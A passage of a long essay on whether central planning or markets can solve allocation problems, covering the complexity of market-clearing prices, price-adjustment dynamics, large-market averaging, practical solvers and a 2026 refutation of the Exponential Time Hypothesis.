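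New products are harder to plan because nobody has data about demand for them. In the discussion of Shalizi's essay, JW Mason argued that capitalism also plans new products, since banks and venture capitalists choose which projects get money. He cited Joseph Schumpeter, who compared banks to Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. Another reader, Luis, answered that there are many such investors and they use different criteria, so a good idea that one rejects can still get money from another. A planned economy could copy this by giving many independent boards their own budgets, but it would then leave some of its most important decisions outside the central plan.

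### AI planners and the planning dilemma

Interest in planning has revived as computers have improved. By 2017, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, was arguing that big data could make a planned economy workable. *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) describes several recent proposals that rely on computer networks and greater computing power.

Ova, an independent researcher, argues that any central replacement for market prices either can't solve the planning problem exactly before its data go out of date or can't get truthful data about preferences and costs. He assumes the problem has at least ten billion variables, along with fixed costs and economies of scale.

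The computational half of the dilemma is a weak argument for markets. A planner can avoid it by accepting a good approximate plan, and Ova himself says that markets only approximate the best allocation. Even if P ≠ NP, a particular economy's plan may not be hard to compute.

Ova puts more weight on the other half. If a planner shares out steel according to how much each factory says it needs, every factory has a reason to exaggerate, and a faster computer would not make their claims more accurate. Charging factories for what they request would discourage exaggeration, but Ova says the planner would then have reinvented prices.

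He supports this with a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. When a buyer and a seller each have private information about what a good is worth to them, no voluntary and self-financing arrangement can guarantee that they make every worthwhile trade. But the theorem applies to markets as much as to planners. A planner who can tax or compel trade can avoid some of its conditions, although that doesn't make the reports honest.

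Ova thinks AI would not remove this problem. An AI planner would learn people's preferences from records of what they bought with limited money. If the planner abolished market prices, it would stop producing those records. Ova calls this an argument, not a theorem, and says that a way of revealing preferences without binding budgets would refute it.

The argument is strongest against a plan with no consumer market. Cockshott and Cottrell's system would still produce data about what consumers prefer, because people with a limited number of labour vouchers would have to choose between a coat and a pair of shoes. It would produce much less data about factories' true costs, because their managers would no longer buy inputs with money they could lose.

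## Whether market-clearing prices exist and can be reached

Ova's argument relies on the information in market prices, but the First Welfare Theorem makes the stronger assumption that prices clear the market for every good at once. Such prices may not exist when goods are indivisible, and when goods are divisible there may be no quick way to find them.

### Two buyers and no clearing prices

Suppose a seller has two items, A and B. Buyer 1 would pay £3 for both together and nothing for either alone. Buyer 2 would pay £2 for A, for B, or for both together. The best allocation gives both items to buyer 1, for a welfare of £3.

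By the First Welfare Theorem, any clearing prices would have to lead to the best allocation, in which buyer 1 gets both items. For buyer 2 to want neither item, each must cost at least £2. The pair would then cost at least £4, which is more than buyer 1 would pay. So no clearing prices exist, even though the best allocation is obvious.

We can see what has gone wrong by relaxing the problem into a linear programme, in which the seller can hand out fractions of bundles. The fractions of each item must add up to no more than one, and so must each buyer's fractions of bundles. The seller can give buyer 1 half of the pair, worth £1.50, and give buyer 2 half of "A alone" and half of "B alone", worth £2 in total. This brings the total value to £3.50, which is 50p more than the best allocation of whole items.

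Clearing prices exist exactly when there is no such gap, meaning that some allocation of whole items is worth as much as the best fractional one. *Why Prices Need Algorithms* (Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2015) builds on this theorem. One direction follows from the proof of the First Welfare Theorem, which still works when the market allocation is compared with fractional ones. It shows that if clearing prices exist, the market allocation is worth at least as much as the best fractional allocation. In the example, the best fractional allocation is worth £3.50 and no allocation of whole items reaches that value, so no clearing prices exist.

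The other half uses shadow prices, which here are £1.50 for each item. At those prices buyer 1 can gain nothing and buyer 2 can gain at most 50p. Any allocation is worth the buyers' gains plus what they pay, and they pay at most £3, so no allocation can be worth more than £3.50. If a whole allocation reaches such a limit, every buyer must be getting the largest gain available and every item with a positive price must have sold, so the shadow prices clear the market.

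Selling items in bundles can restore clearing prices. *Combinatorial Walrasian Equilibrium* (Feldman, Gravin and Lucier, 2013) studies sellers who bundle items before selling them. If this seller offers A and B only as a pair, any price between £2 and £3 clears the market. But the seller has to know which items belong together, and with many items, working that out can be as hard as the allocation problem.

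Accepting approximate prices does not always help either. According to *Indivisible Markets with Good Approximate Equilibrium Prices*, Xiaotie Deng, Christos Papadimitriou and Shmuel Safra proved that getting within some fixed percentage of the best allocation is NP-hard when goods are indivisible. Goods in every real market are indivisible to some degree, although this matters less when there are many copies of each good.

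### The gross-substitutes condition

Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that there is no gap if items are gross substitutes for every buyer, meaning that raising the price of some items never makes a buyer drop another. In Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen's example, when coffee becomes more expensive, people want more tea but may want less dessert.

Buyer 2 satisfies the condition because he only ever wants one item. Buyer 1 violates it because she wants both A and B when each costs £1, but wants neither if the price of A rises to £2.50, even though B still costs £1.

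An auction shows why the gross substitutes condition matters. Prices start at zero, and anyone can take an item from its current holder by bidding a small amount ε more. Under gross substitutes, a bidder who loses one item still wants the others she holds, so an item that has received a bid always has a holder. The auction continues until nobody wants to bid again. The lecture notes *Competitive Equilibrium and Gross Substitutes* prove that with m items, it ends within mε of an equilibrium. For 100 items and bids that rise by a penny, the error is at most £1.

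The same auction fails with buyers 1 and 2. They bid against each other until the pair costs just over £3 and buyer 1 drops out. Buyer 2 keeps one item, and the other, priced at about £1.50, has no buyer. Paes Leme's *Gross Substitutability* describes gross substitutes as exactly the condition that lets this kind of price adjustment reach equilibrium when goods are indivisible.

The gross substitutes condition is hard to relax. Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti, and later Paul Milgrom, showed that for any kind of buyer who violates it, some markets that combine buyers of that kind with buyers who each want a single item have no clearing prices. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen think the condition is too strict to hold often in practice.

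When clearing prices exist, finding them need not take long. *Computing Walrasian Equilibria* (Paes Leme and Wong, 2015) gives an algorithm that announces prices and uses only the total demand for each item at those prices. With n items, it needs roughly n announcements and n³ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. These figures exclude the work buyers do to decide what they want at each set of prices.

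### Why hard allocation problems can lack clearing prices

Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen compare the allocation problem with the demand problem, in which a single buyer sees the prices and works out her best bundle. They prove that if clearing prices exist in every market with a certain kind of buyer, the allocation problem for those buyers is at most polynomially harder than the demand problem.

The proof uses the linear programme. With 50 items and five buyers, the programme has a variable for each pair of buyer and bundle, or more than 5 × 10¹⁵ variables. But its dual, the corresponding problem of finding shadow prices, has only 55 variables, one price for each item and one gain for each buyer. A technique called the ellipsoid method can solve the dual without listing all its constraints. For each set of prices and gains the method tries, it is enough to check whether any buyer could gain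 more than the gain set for her, by asking each buyer for her best bundle at those prices.

A polynomial number of such questions is enough to find the value of the best fractional allocation. If clearing prices always exist, this value is also the highest possible welfare, so the allocation problem is easy whenever the demand problem is. Therefore, if the demand problem is easy but the allocation problem is NP-hard, some markets have no clearing prices unless P = NP.

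The argument is unusual because it uses computational difficulty to show that clearing prices can fail to exist, even though their existence doesn't depend on computers. One application has buyers whose values for different desserts add up to a limit, beyond which more dessert adds nothing. Finding one buyer's best bundle is a knapsack problem, which is easy when the values are modest whole numbers. Allocating desserts among many buyers is as hard as packing boxes of different sizes into bins, which is NP-hard even with modest numbers. Because of this difference in difficulty, some dessert market must lack clearing prices if P ≠ NP.

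The theorem also applies when buyers value some pairs of items more together than apart, and no pair less. Each buyer can find her own best bundle in polynomial time, but the allocation problem is NP-hard. The theorem does not show how often such markets lack clearing prices. It also assumes that buyers have no budget limits and value leftover money at face value.

More complicated prices may not help. If buyers want at most two items each, a seller could set a price for every pair as well as every item. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen prove that some markets would still have no clearing prices, unless all NP problems have short proofs of their "no" answers. The seller could also charge each buyer a personal price for each bundle, equal to the bundle's value to that buyer. Such prices always support the best allocation, but checking that no other allocation would earn the seller more means solving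 the allocation problem again.

### Price adjustment and Scarf's counterexample

Market-clearing prices exist when goods are divisible, but an economy still has to find them. Walras thought sellers would grope towards them in a process he called tâtonnement. The price of a good rises when buyers want more than the available supply and falls when they want less. A seller needs to know only the excess demand for the good they sell.

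*Tractable General Equilibrium* (Goktas, Chura and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of this idea. Economists hoped at first that the process would converge in every competitive economy. In 1958, Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proved that it converges if total demand is as consistent as a single sensible shopper's, or if all goods are gross substitutes. In 2005, Bruno Codenotti and colleagues showed that under gross substitutes, a step-by-step version gets close to equilibrium in polynomial time.

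Herbert Scarf showed in 1960 that prices may never reach market-clearing levels, even if they rise for goods in excess demand and fall for goods in excess supply. His example has three goods and three people, each of whom owns one unit of one good and wants two goods in equal amounts. The first person owns good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2, the second owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and the third owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. Markets clear only when all three prices are equal, and each person then sells half of what they own.

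The table shows excess demand when one good costs twice as much as the others.

| Prices of goods 1, 2 and 3 | Excess demand for good 1 | Excess demand for good 2 | Excess demand for good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 0 | +1/6 | −1/6 |
| 1, 2, 1 | −1/6 | 0 | +1/6 |
| 1, 1, 2 | +1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |

In the first row, good 1 is too expensive, but its price has no tendency to fall, because the third person buys less of it and the first person, made richer by the high price, keeps exactly that much more. The price of good 2 rises instead, and each good becomes too expensive in turn.

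If prices change continuously at a rate equal to excess demand, the sum of the squared prices and the product of the prices stay constant. In all three rows, the sum of squares is 6 and the product is 2. Equal prices with the same sum of squares would each be √2, and their product would be about 2.83. Since the product stays at 2, prices can never become equal, and they cycle forever. If prices change in steps, they spiral away from equilibrium.

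Other processes converge more reliably but need more information. *Effective Price Mechanisms* (Simon and Saari 1978) discusses methods that also use the rate at which demand for each good responds to every price. With 1,000 goods, there are a million such rates. The paper proves that any process that always converges needs nearly as much information. *Iterative Price Mechanisms* (Saari 1985) shows that any step-by-step process using a finite amount of information about excess demand will fail to converge in some economy, even with two goods.

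Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved a related limit on speed in 2010. They considered processes that can use all past prices and excess demands to choose new prices. Suppose the aim is to bring excess demand for every good below a fraction ε of its supply. No such process can guarantee this in every market if the time it may take grows only polynomially with 1/ε and the number of goods. Getting close to the equilibrium prices is even harder. Even for markets with three goods and a single equilibrium, no fixed number of periods is enough to get within a given distance of those prices in every market.

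Neither result assumes that P ≠ NP or that any PPAD problem is hard. A process with unlimited computing power would face the same limits, because its only information about buyers is what they demand at the prices it tries. However, the theorem covers the whole class of markets in which people have strictly concave values, so a process could still be fast in the markets that matter.

Goktas and colleagues propose a process that takes a trial step, measures excess demand there, and uses it to adjust the original prices. At prices of 2, 1 and 1 in Scarf's economy, ordinary adjustment leaves the price of good 1 unchanged. At trial prices of 2, 1.17 and 0.83, about 7% of good 1 would go unsold, so the new process lowers its price immediately. The process converges in Scarf's economy and did so in simulated economies with up to 1,000 consumers and 1,000 goods. Convergence is guaranteed only if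 excess demand does not change too abruptly along the path prices take, which is hard to check before running the process. Sellers would also need a way to announce trial prices without trading at them.

### Markets in which finding prices is PPAD-hard

In some markets, it is also hard for a computer to skip price adjustment and calculate the clearing prices directly, even if it has everybody's values. Codenotti, Saberi and colleagues show in *Leontief Economies Encode Nonzero Sum Two-Player Games* how to turn any two-player game into a Leontief economy, a market in which everyone wants goods in fixed proportions, as in Scarf's example. The market has one trader and one good for each strategy. The traders who stand for one player's strategies want only the goods that the other player's traders own, in proportions that depend on the game's payoffs.

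Each Nash equilibrium of the game then matches an equilibrium of the market. A player uses a strategy with positive probability exactly when the corresponding good has a positive price. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, so finding clearing prices in these markets is PPAD-hard.

Such goods cause no difficulty in Fisher markets, where budgets are fixed. In an exchange market, a trader's income rises with the prices of the goods she sells, and this kept prices from settling in Scarf's economy.

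Chen, Dai and colleagues (2009), in *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities*, found that market-clearing prices can be computationally hard to find even when no one needs to combine goods. In their markets, the value a trader places on each good is piecewise linear and doesn't depend on what else she buys. For example, she might value the first kilo of rice at £3 and each further kilo at £1. Later work extended the result to Fisher markets.

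*The Complexity of Non-Monotone Markets* (Chen, Paparas and Yannakakis, 2012) identifies where finding approximate clearing prices becomes hard for a family of preferences that economists often use in applied models. These preferences have a constant elasticity of substitution, which measures how much people switch between two goods when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is at least 1/2, so that a 1% change in relative price shifts relative purchases by at least 0.5%, a computer can find approximate clearing prices in polynomial time. For any fixed elasticity below 1/2, the problem is PPAD-complete.

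| Buyers' values | Buyers bring money (Fisher market) | Buyers bring goods (exchange market) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Constant elasticity of 1/2 or more | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Constant elasticity below 1/2 | Polynomial time | PPAD-complete |
| Fixed proportions | Polynomial time | PPAD-hard |
| Piecewise-linear | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

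They also proved, more generally, that finding approximate clearing prices is PPAD-hard when some traders have linear values and others can cause demand for a good to rise when its price rises. Demand can rise this way, for instance, because the higher price makes the people who sell the good richer.

All these results concern the worst case, and they rule out fast algorithms only if some PPAD problem is hard. They also assume that clearing prices exist. Codenotti and colleagues show that, without the usual conditions for existence, deciding whether a Leontief economy has an equilibrium is NP-hard.

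### Prices that almost clear the market

A market might work well enough if supply and demand were only roughly equal. For years the hardness results applied only to tiny errors. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) point out in *Pure-Circuit* that these results did not rule out a fast algorithm with an error of 0.001, which would satisfy most practical needs.

*Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) proves hardness for much larger errors. With piecewise-linear values, it is PPAD-complete to find prices at which demand for every good is within a fraction ε of its supply, for any fixed ε below 1/11 (about 9%). The same limit applies to exchange markets.

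The proof builds a logic circuit out of buyers. Each good stands for a variable, with a high price meaning 1 and a low price meaning 0. A buyer can act as a NOT gate, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, by first buying a fixed amount of good X and then spending the rest of her budget on good Y. When X is cheap, she has plenty left and pushes up the price of Y, and when X is expensive, she has little left and Y stays cheap. Finding prices that almost clear the market means finding values that satisfy every gate in a circuit with loops, which is PPAD-complete.

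The result applies to finding prices at which every good clears to within 9%, so it does not rule out a fast way to clear almost all goods while leaving a few with large shortages or surpluses.

Another option is to make supply equal demand exactly but give buyers bundles slightly worse than the best they could afford. This is often more realistic, since a shopper may not notice a small loss, while a 5% shortage means somebody goes without. A computer can guarantee every buyer at least 50% of the value of their best affordable bundle by finding the allocation with the highest Nash welfare, which takes polynomial time, and then setting suitable prices.

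Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles and the Need for a PCP* that, if a conjecture called PCP-for-PPAD is true, the guarantee cannot come arbitrarily close to 100% unless every PPAD problem is easy. Under this conjecture, some circuit problems stay PPAD-hard even if a solution may break a small fixed fraction of the gates. The hardness holds when all buyers have the same budget and value each good at a constant rate up to a limit. It also holds if every good only has to clear to within any fixed fraction below 1/9, which improves on the earlier 1/11.

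Nobody has proved the conjecture. The paper shows that, for a broad class of markets that includes the ones in the proof, guaranteeing every buyer a nearly optimal bundle is PPAD-hard for some fixed error if and only if the conjecture is true. That error could be very small, so an efficient algorithm that guarantees every buyer 90% or even 99% of the optimal value might still exist.

### Whether players could learn to reach an equilibrium

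Economists often reply that people will eventually reach an equilibrium through experience, however hard it is to compute. Computer scientists have studied this claim most closely for Nash equilibria in games.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, describe a two-player game with three strategies per player. They show that if a rule for adjusting strategies is continuous, involves no randomness and leaves strategies unchanged at an equilibrium, it cannot converge to the game's Nash equilibria from every starting point. More computing power would not help, because the obstacle is geometric. The equilibria form a ring, while the space of possible strategies has no hole.

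That game depends on exact ties between payoffs, which are rare. In games without such ties, a convergent rule always exists. One simple rule moves straight towards a Nash equilibrium chosen in advance. But somebody must already have found that equilibrium, so the rule does not explain how players would learn it.

In *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) conjecture that every convergent rule has a similar problem. Their Impossibility Conjecture states that if each step of such a rule were quick to compute in all games without ties, P would equal PPAD. They prove that three kinds of rule cannot have quick steps unless certain complexity classes are equal, which most theorists believe is false. For the simple rule just described, those classes are P and PPAD.

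The general conjecture remains open. It does not follow from the hardness of finding Nash equilibria, because each step of a rule could be quick to compute even if the rule needs exponentially many steps. The paper also shows that a common type of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and uses only its outputs, is unlikely to settle the question.

The conjecture is about strategies in games, so it would not directly limit how prices move. Its practical implications would also be modest, because it is compatible with rules that converge in most games, and random search eventually gets close to an equilibrium, though only after exponential time.

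### Whether the hardness counts against markets or the model

Monroe's *Can Markets Compute Equilibria?* (2009), an International Monetary Fund working paper, presents the PPAD results as a reason to doubt that complex markets find equilibrium prices. The fastest known methods for finding these prices in a simple exchange economy, where people want goods in fixed proportions, take time that grows exponentially with the number of goods. *Non-Separable, Quasiconcave Utilities are Easy* (2010) calls the PPAD results a "serious blow" to attempts to confirm Adam Smith's invisible hand with algorithms.

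Real markets may never be in equilibrium. People keep trading whether or not anyone has found clearing prices, as in Axtell's model of decentralized exchange. If computing an equilibrium is hard, equilibrium may be the wrong description of what markets do. *Tâtonnement in Homothetic Fisher Markets* (2023) describes a common view in computer science that equilibrium is a justified model only if a natural and fast process leads to it, which would make hardness a reason to doubt the model.

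A market can also reach a good allocation without clearing prices. In the example with two buyers, no separate prices for A and B would have led to the best allocation, but the seller could reach it by negotiating to sell both items to buyer 1 for £2.50.

However, anyone who replies that markets are rarely at equilibrium can no longer use the First Welfare Theorem to show that they are efficient. The reply also weakens economic forecasts that compare calculated equilibria before and after a policy change. Scarf researched how to compute prices in order to make such comparisons.

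A partial defence of equilibrium is that markets rarely have to find prices from scratch. Cole, Fleischer and Rastogi (2010) ask why a well-functioning market might stay at or near equilibrium prices, and study when simple adjustments bring prices back quickly while trade continues. This defence works best in markets where price adjustment converges anyway.

Goktas and colleagues note that engineers use price adjustment in working computer systems, for transactions on cryptocurrency blockchains and for sharing work across networks. If prices in such a system cycled as they do in Scarf's example, the market itself would be failing, not just a model of it, and its designers would have to change the adjustment rule.

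## Whether worst-case hardness matters for real economies

The hardness results for allocating goods and finding prices concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but real economies may rarely produce those inputs. Ben Golub made this argument in Pacific Standard in reply to Papadimitriou. Its strongest form comes from a theorem about large markets, where the problems caused by indivisible goods can average out.

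### Why indivisibility matters less in large markets

In the earlier example with no clearing prices, buyer 1 would pay £3 for items A and B together, and buyer 2 would pay £2 for either. Now suppose there are two buyers of each kind and two of each item. At £1.50 an item, buyers of the first kind are indifferent between buying the pair and buying nothing, so one can buy it while the other stays out. Each buyer of the second kind buys one item and gains 50p. Everything sells, and welfare is £7, as high as it would be if the seller could hand out fractions of bundles.

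With 1,001 of each kind of buyer and each item, the best allocation of whole items is worth 50p less than the fractional optimum. That 50p is about 0.014% of the fractional optimum, compared with 14% in the original market.

Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman proved the theorem behind this pattern, and Ross Starr applied it to markets in 1969. Suppose n parties share m resources and each has a list of possible plans, such as bundles to buy. If parties may mix their plans in fractions, a linear programme can find the best allocation. It has one constraint for each resource and one for each party, whose fractions must add up to 1. Some best solution has no more non-zero fractions than constraints, so it has at most n + m. Each party needs at least one non-zero fraction, which leaves at most m extra fractions. At most m parties therefore mix plans, and each of the others has one whole plan.

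A party's non-convexity is the most value it could gain by mixing plans rather than following the best single plan that uses no more resources. Jean-Pierre Aubin and Ivar Ekeland showed in 1976 that the total loss from indivisibility is at most about (m + 1) times the largest non-convexity of any single party. In the example, m is 2 and the largest non-convexity is £3, so the loss can't exceed £9, even with millions of buyers. Starr showed that at some prices almost everyone gets a bundle they most want, and the mismatch between supply and demand does not grow with the number of people.

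A rough calculation, not a published estimate, shows how strong the bound can be. With 1,000 resources and a million parties, the loss per party is at most 1,001/1,000,000, or about 0.1%, of the largest non-convexity. If the largest non-convexity is about as large as the value an average party receives, the economy loses at most about 0.1% of the highest possible welfare. A computer can also find such an allocation quickly by solving the linear programme and then replacing the few mixtures with whole plans, as long as each party can work out its own best plan at given prices.

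This doesn't contradict the proof that the friends auction is hard even to approximate, because that auction usually has more items than bidders, and the bound then exceeds the total value at stake.

Real economies may be in the same position. If a good in each place is counted separately, as in the estimates for a national plan, there are 12 billion resources, more than the world's eight billion people. The same rough calculation then limits the loss to 1.5 times the largest non-convexity per person. This bound is uninformative, because replacing every mixture in the economy would lose no more than one non-convexity per person. Counting each date separately makes m larger still.

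The bound also depends on the largest party. If a railway's non-convexity is a thousand times the value an average party receives, the bound rises from 0.1% to 100%.

The theorem is more useful when applied to one market at a time. A town's bakers sell a few kinds of bread to thousands of people, so indivisibility matters very little. But a factory that needs a particular spare part on Tuesday may be the only buyer, in which case averaging across buyers can't help. Resources in surplus don't count towards m, but how much this helps is an empirical question.

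### What practical solvers can do

Even when the averaging argument fails, a particular instance of a hard problem may be easy to solve. In the worst case, the best known algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities, takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. In 2006, David Applegate and colleagues nevertheless found a route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. Engineers routinely check computer chips by running satisfiability solvers on formulas with millions of variables, and airlines assign their crews using integer programming, which adds whole-number restrictions to a linear programme.

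One reason for this success is that many real problems almost split into separate parts. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) gives the example of 100 switches and a list of rules about how to set them. Trying every setting takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps. If the switches form two groups of 50 and no rule involves both groups, a computer can handle each group separately in 2⁵⁰ steps, which cuts the total work by a factor of more than 500 trillion. A problem's treewidth measures how far it is from splitting in this way. When the treewidth is small, a computer can find an exact solution quickly.

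Randomly generated problems usually don't split into smaller problems that can be solved separately, because their rules link every part to every other. An economy probably splits only partly. A hairdresser in one town has little effect on hairdressers in another, but they all depend on the same large electricity, freight and credit systems.

Solvers also fail on some small problems. Random formulas with three variables in each clause are hardest at about 4.26 clauses per variable, where they change from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. Solvers can also struggle to show that 31 people can't each have their own house when there are only 30 houses, though a person can see this by counting. Most satisfiability solvers rely on a type of reasoning called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of steps resolution needs to show this grows exponentially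 with the number of houses. A solver's record on past problems is therefore good evidence about similar problems, but weaker evidence about a new kind of market.

### Average cases and small random changes

Theorists study typical cases in two main ways. They can generate inputs at random and measure an algorithm's average running time, or they can use smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2001. Smoothed analysis calculates the average running time when an input's numbers are slightly changed at random, then takes the worst such average over all inputs. Spielman and Teng used it to explain why the simplex method for linear programmes is fast in practice, although it takes exponential time on some inputs.

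Some hard allocation problems become tractable under smoothed analysis, which considers slight random changes to a problem's inputs. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking showed that such changes to the values make the knapsack problem solvable in polynomial time on average. The knapsack problem is hard only when its numbers are very long, and noise makes their last digits unimportant. The friends auction, by contrast, is hard even when every bidder's value is exactly £1. Its difficulty comes from who wants which items, and noise in the values doesn't change that.

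The results for equilibria are also mixed. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved in 2005 that a simple search quickly finds a Nash equilibrium in most random two-player games, because these games usually have one that uses only a few strategies. But Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Teng showed that adding slight random noise to the payoffs does not make the worst games easy, unless randomized algorithms can solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time. Li-Sha Huang and Teng proved the same for exchange markets in which people want goods in fixed proportions.

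None of these models describes a real economy very well. In a random game, knowing the payoff from one strategy doesn't help predict the payoff from another, whereas a firm that knows the cost of making 100 chairs can guess the cost of making 110.

### Whether competition leaves the hard problems behind

A critic can reply that markets don't face typical problems, because traders solve the easy ones first. The remaining opportunities would then be mostly hard ones, like the ten plots of land that nobody has thought to combine. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the loss is large. If traders have already captured 95% of the possible gains, the market is 95% efficient, however hard the rest are to find.

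Competition could also make problems harder by removing slack. An airline with plenty of spare aircraft can easily find a workable timetable. Selling the spare aircraft saves money but leaves fewer workable timetables, much as adding clauses to a formula moves it towards the difficult range around 4.26 clauses per variable. But firms also have good reasons to keep their problems simple, and they accept some inefficiency to do so, for example by using standard container sizes and weekly timetables.

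The argument is most convincing when someone profits from the difficulty. The bank in the earlier derivatives example chose where to hide its bad mortgages, so its buyers had no reason to expect a typical case.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

How hard the worst cases are is partly conjecture. 3-SAT is the satisfiability problem described earlier, for formulas whose clauses have at most three variables each, such as "a or b or not c". Trying every combination of true and false for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms.

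OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the running time for n variables and m clauses as (n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n). The O in each exponent hides a constant factor. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so no fixed c can be a lower limit. The ratio shrinks slowly, from about 0.71 for a million variables to 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰.

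Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation. An internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies' results have computer-checked proofs.

Dias and Lima explain one version of OpenAI's algorithm with a small example. There are three switches and two rules: "1 or 2 must be on" and "2 or 3 must be on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. The problem doesn't split, because both rules mention switch 2. The algorithm counts the valid settings as follows:

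1. Add a dial, T, that gradually replaces switch 2 with switch 3 in the second rule. The number of valid settings becomes a formula in T, which equals the true count when T = 0.
2. Set T to 1. The second rule now mentions only switch 3, so the problem splits. Switches 1 and 2 have three valid settings and switch 3 has one, which makes 3 × 1 = 3.
3. Work out how fast the total changes with T at that point. Here it falls by 2 for each unit of T.
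4. Follow the line back to T = 0, where the total is 3 + 2 = 5.

Larger problems produce curves instead of straight lines, so the algorithm needs several dial positions. It also can't cut every link between the parts, and has to try every possible value of a few summaries, such as how many switches in a team are on. Most of the proof shows that these steps together take less than 2ⁿ time.

### Why P versus NP is still open

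The new running time is still far from polynomial. With a million variables, an algorithm that runs in n³ steps takes about 2⁶⁰ steps, while OpenAI's formula gives 2 raised to the power of about 700,000 times an unstated constant.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm can decide whether a formula of length L is satisfiable in 2^(L^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. OpenAI's algorithm does not reduce the exponent that far, so it does not refute SH.

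For many NP problems, the refutation doesn't give faster algorithms. Fortnow and Gasarch give two examples, the travelling salesman problem and Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. The best algorithms for these still take roughly 2ⁿ and 2^(n/2) steps, respectively. Translating either problem into 3-SAT takes too many variables for the new algorithm to help. One obvious way to encode a route through 50 cities uses a variable for each city in each position, or 2,500 variables. The new algorithm would have to cut the exponent from 2,500 to about 50 just to match the existing method.

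In theory, the friends auction does gain a faster algorithm. It is the same problem as finding a largest independent set, which *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists among the problems that now have an algorithm faster than any fixed exponential. The paper reports no such improvement for problems whose solution must form a connected network. The natural way to write that requirement as a formula uses about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n cancels the saving.

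The refutation changes nothing for problems of any realistic size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the refutation's own settings that its best algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. Dias and Lima asked instead when the proof guarantees any improvement on 2ⁿ steps. They found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the number of variables and clauses must have more than a billion binary digits.

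### Economic results that depended on the hypothesis

Most of the hardness results about markets in earlier sections do not assume ETH. The table shows what the main results assume and the current status of each assumption.

| Result | Assumption | Status of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The best allocation is hard to find or approximate | P ≠ NP | Open, widely believed |
| Selling items separately has limited welfare guarantees | None, for the limits based on communication | – |
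| Clearing prices are hard to find in some markets | P ≠ PPAD | Open, widely believed |
| The best approximate Nash equilibrium is hard to find | ETH | False |
| Any approximate Nash equilibrium is hard to find | ETH for PPAD | Open |

The fourth result concerns two-player games in which each player has N strategies and some approximate equilibria are much better for the players than others. An algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta takes roughly N^(log N) steps to find one whose welfare is close to that of the best equilibrium, which is about 10³⁰ steps for 1,000 strategies. *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^o(log n)-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, 2014) proves that a much faster algorithm would refute ETH. ETH is unproven but widely believed, so the result is evidence that no such algorithm exists.

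A slightly weaker version of their result still holds under SH. Their proof turns a formula of length n into a game with about 2^√n strategies. The game imitates a referee who questions two partners separately, each about a random set of roughly √n parts of the formula. As in the birthday paradox, two sets of that size probably contain related parts, so the referee is likely to catch partners who give inconsistent answers. A polynomial-time algorithm for the game would therefore solve satisfiability in about 2^√n steps, which is far fewer than OpenAI's algorithm takes and few enough to refute SH.

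Brunner and colleagues prove a general theorem that covers slow translations like this one. Applied here, it would rule out any algorithm that takes N^((log N)^c) steps, where c is a fixed power below 1, such as 0.99. The original limit was only slightly higher. Elad Hazan and Robert Krauthgamer also gave earlier evidence that the problem is hard, based on the difficulty of finding a group hidden in a random network whose members are all connected to one another.

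*Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2017) lists other results that relied on ETH and the same referee technique. They include results on how an informed party should reveal information to the players of a zero-sum game, and on how to find the group of k people with the most friendships among them. Brunner and colleagues recover a hardness result for the second problem under SH.

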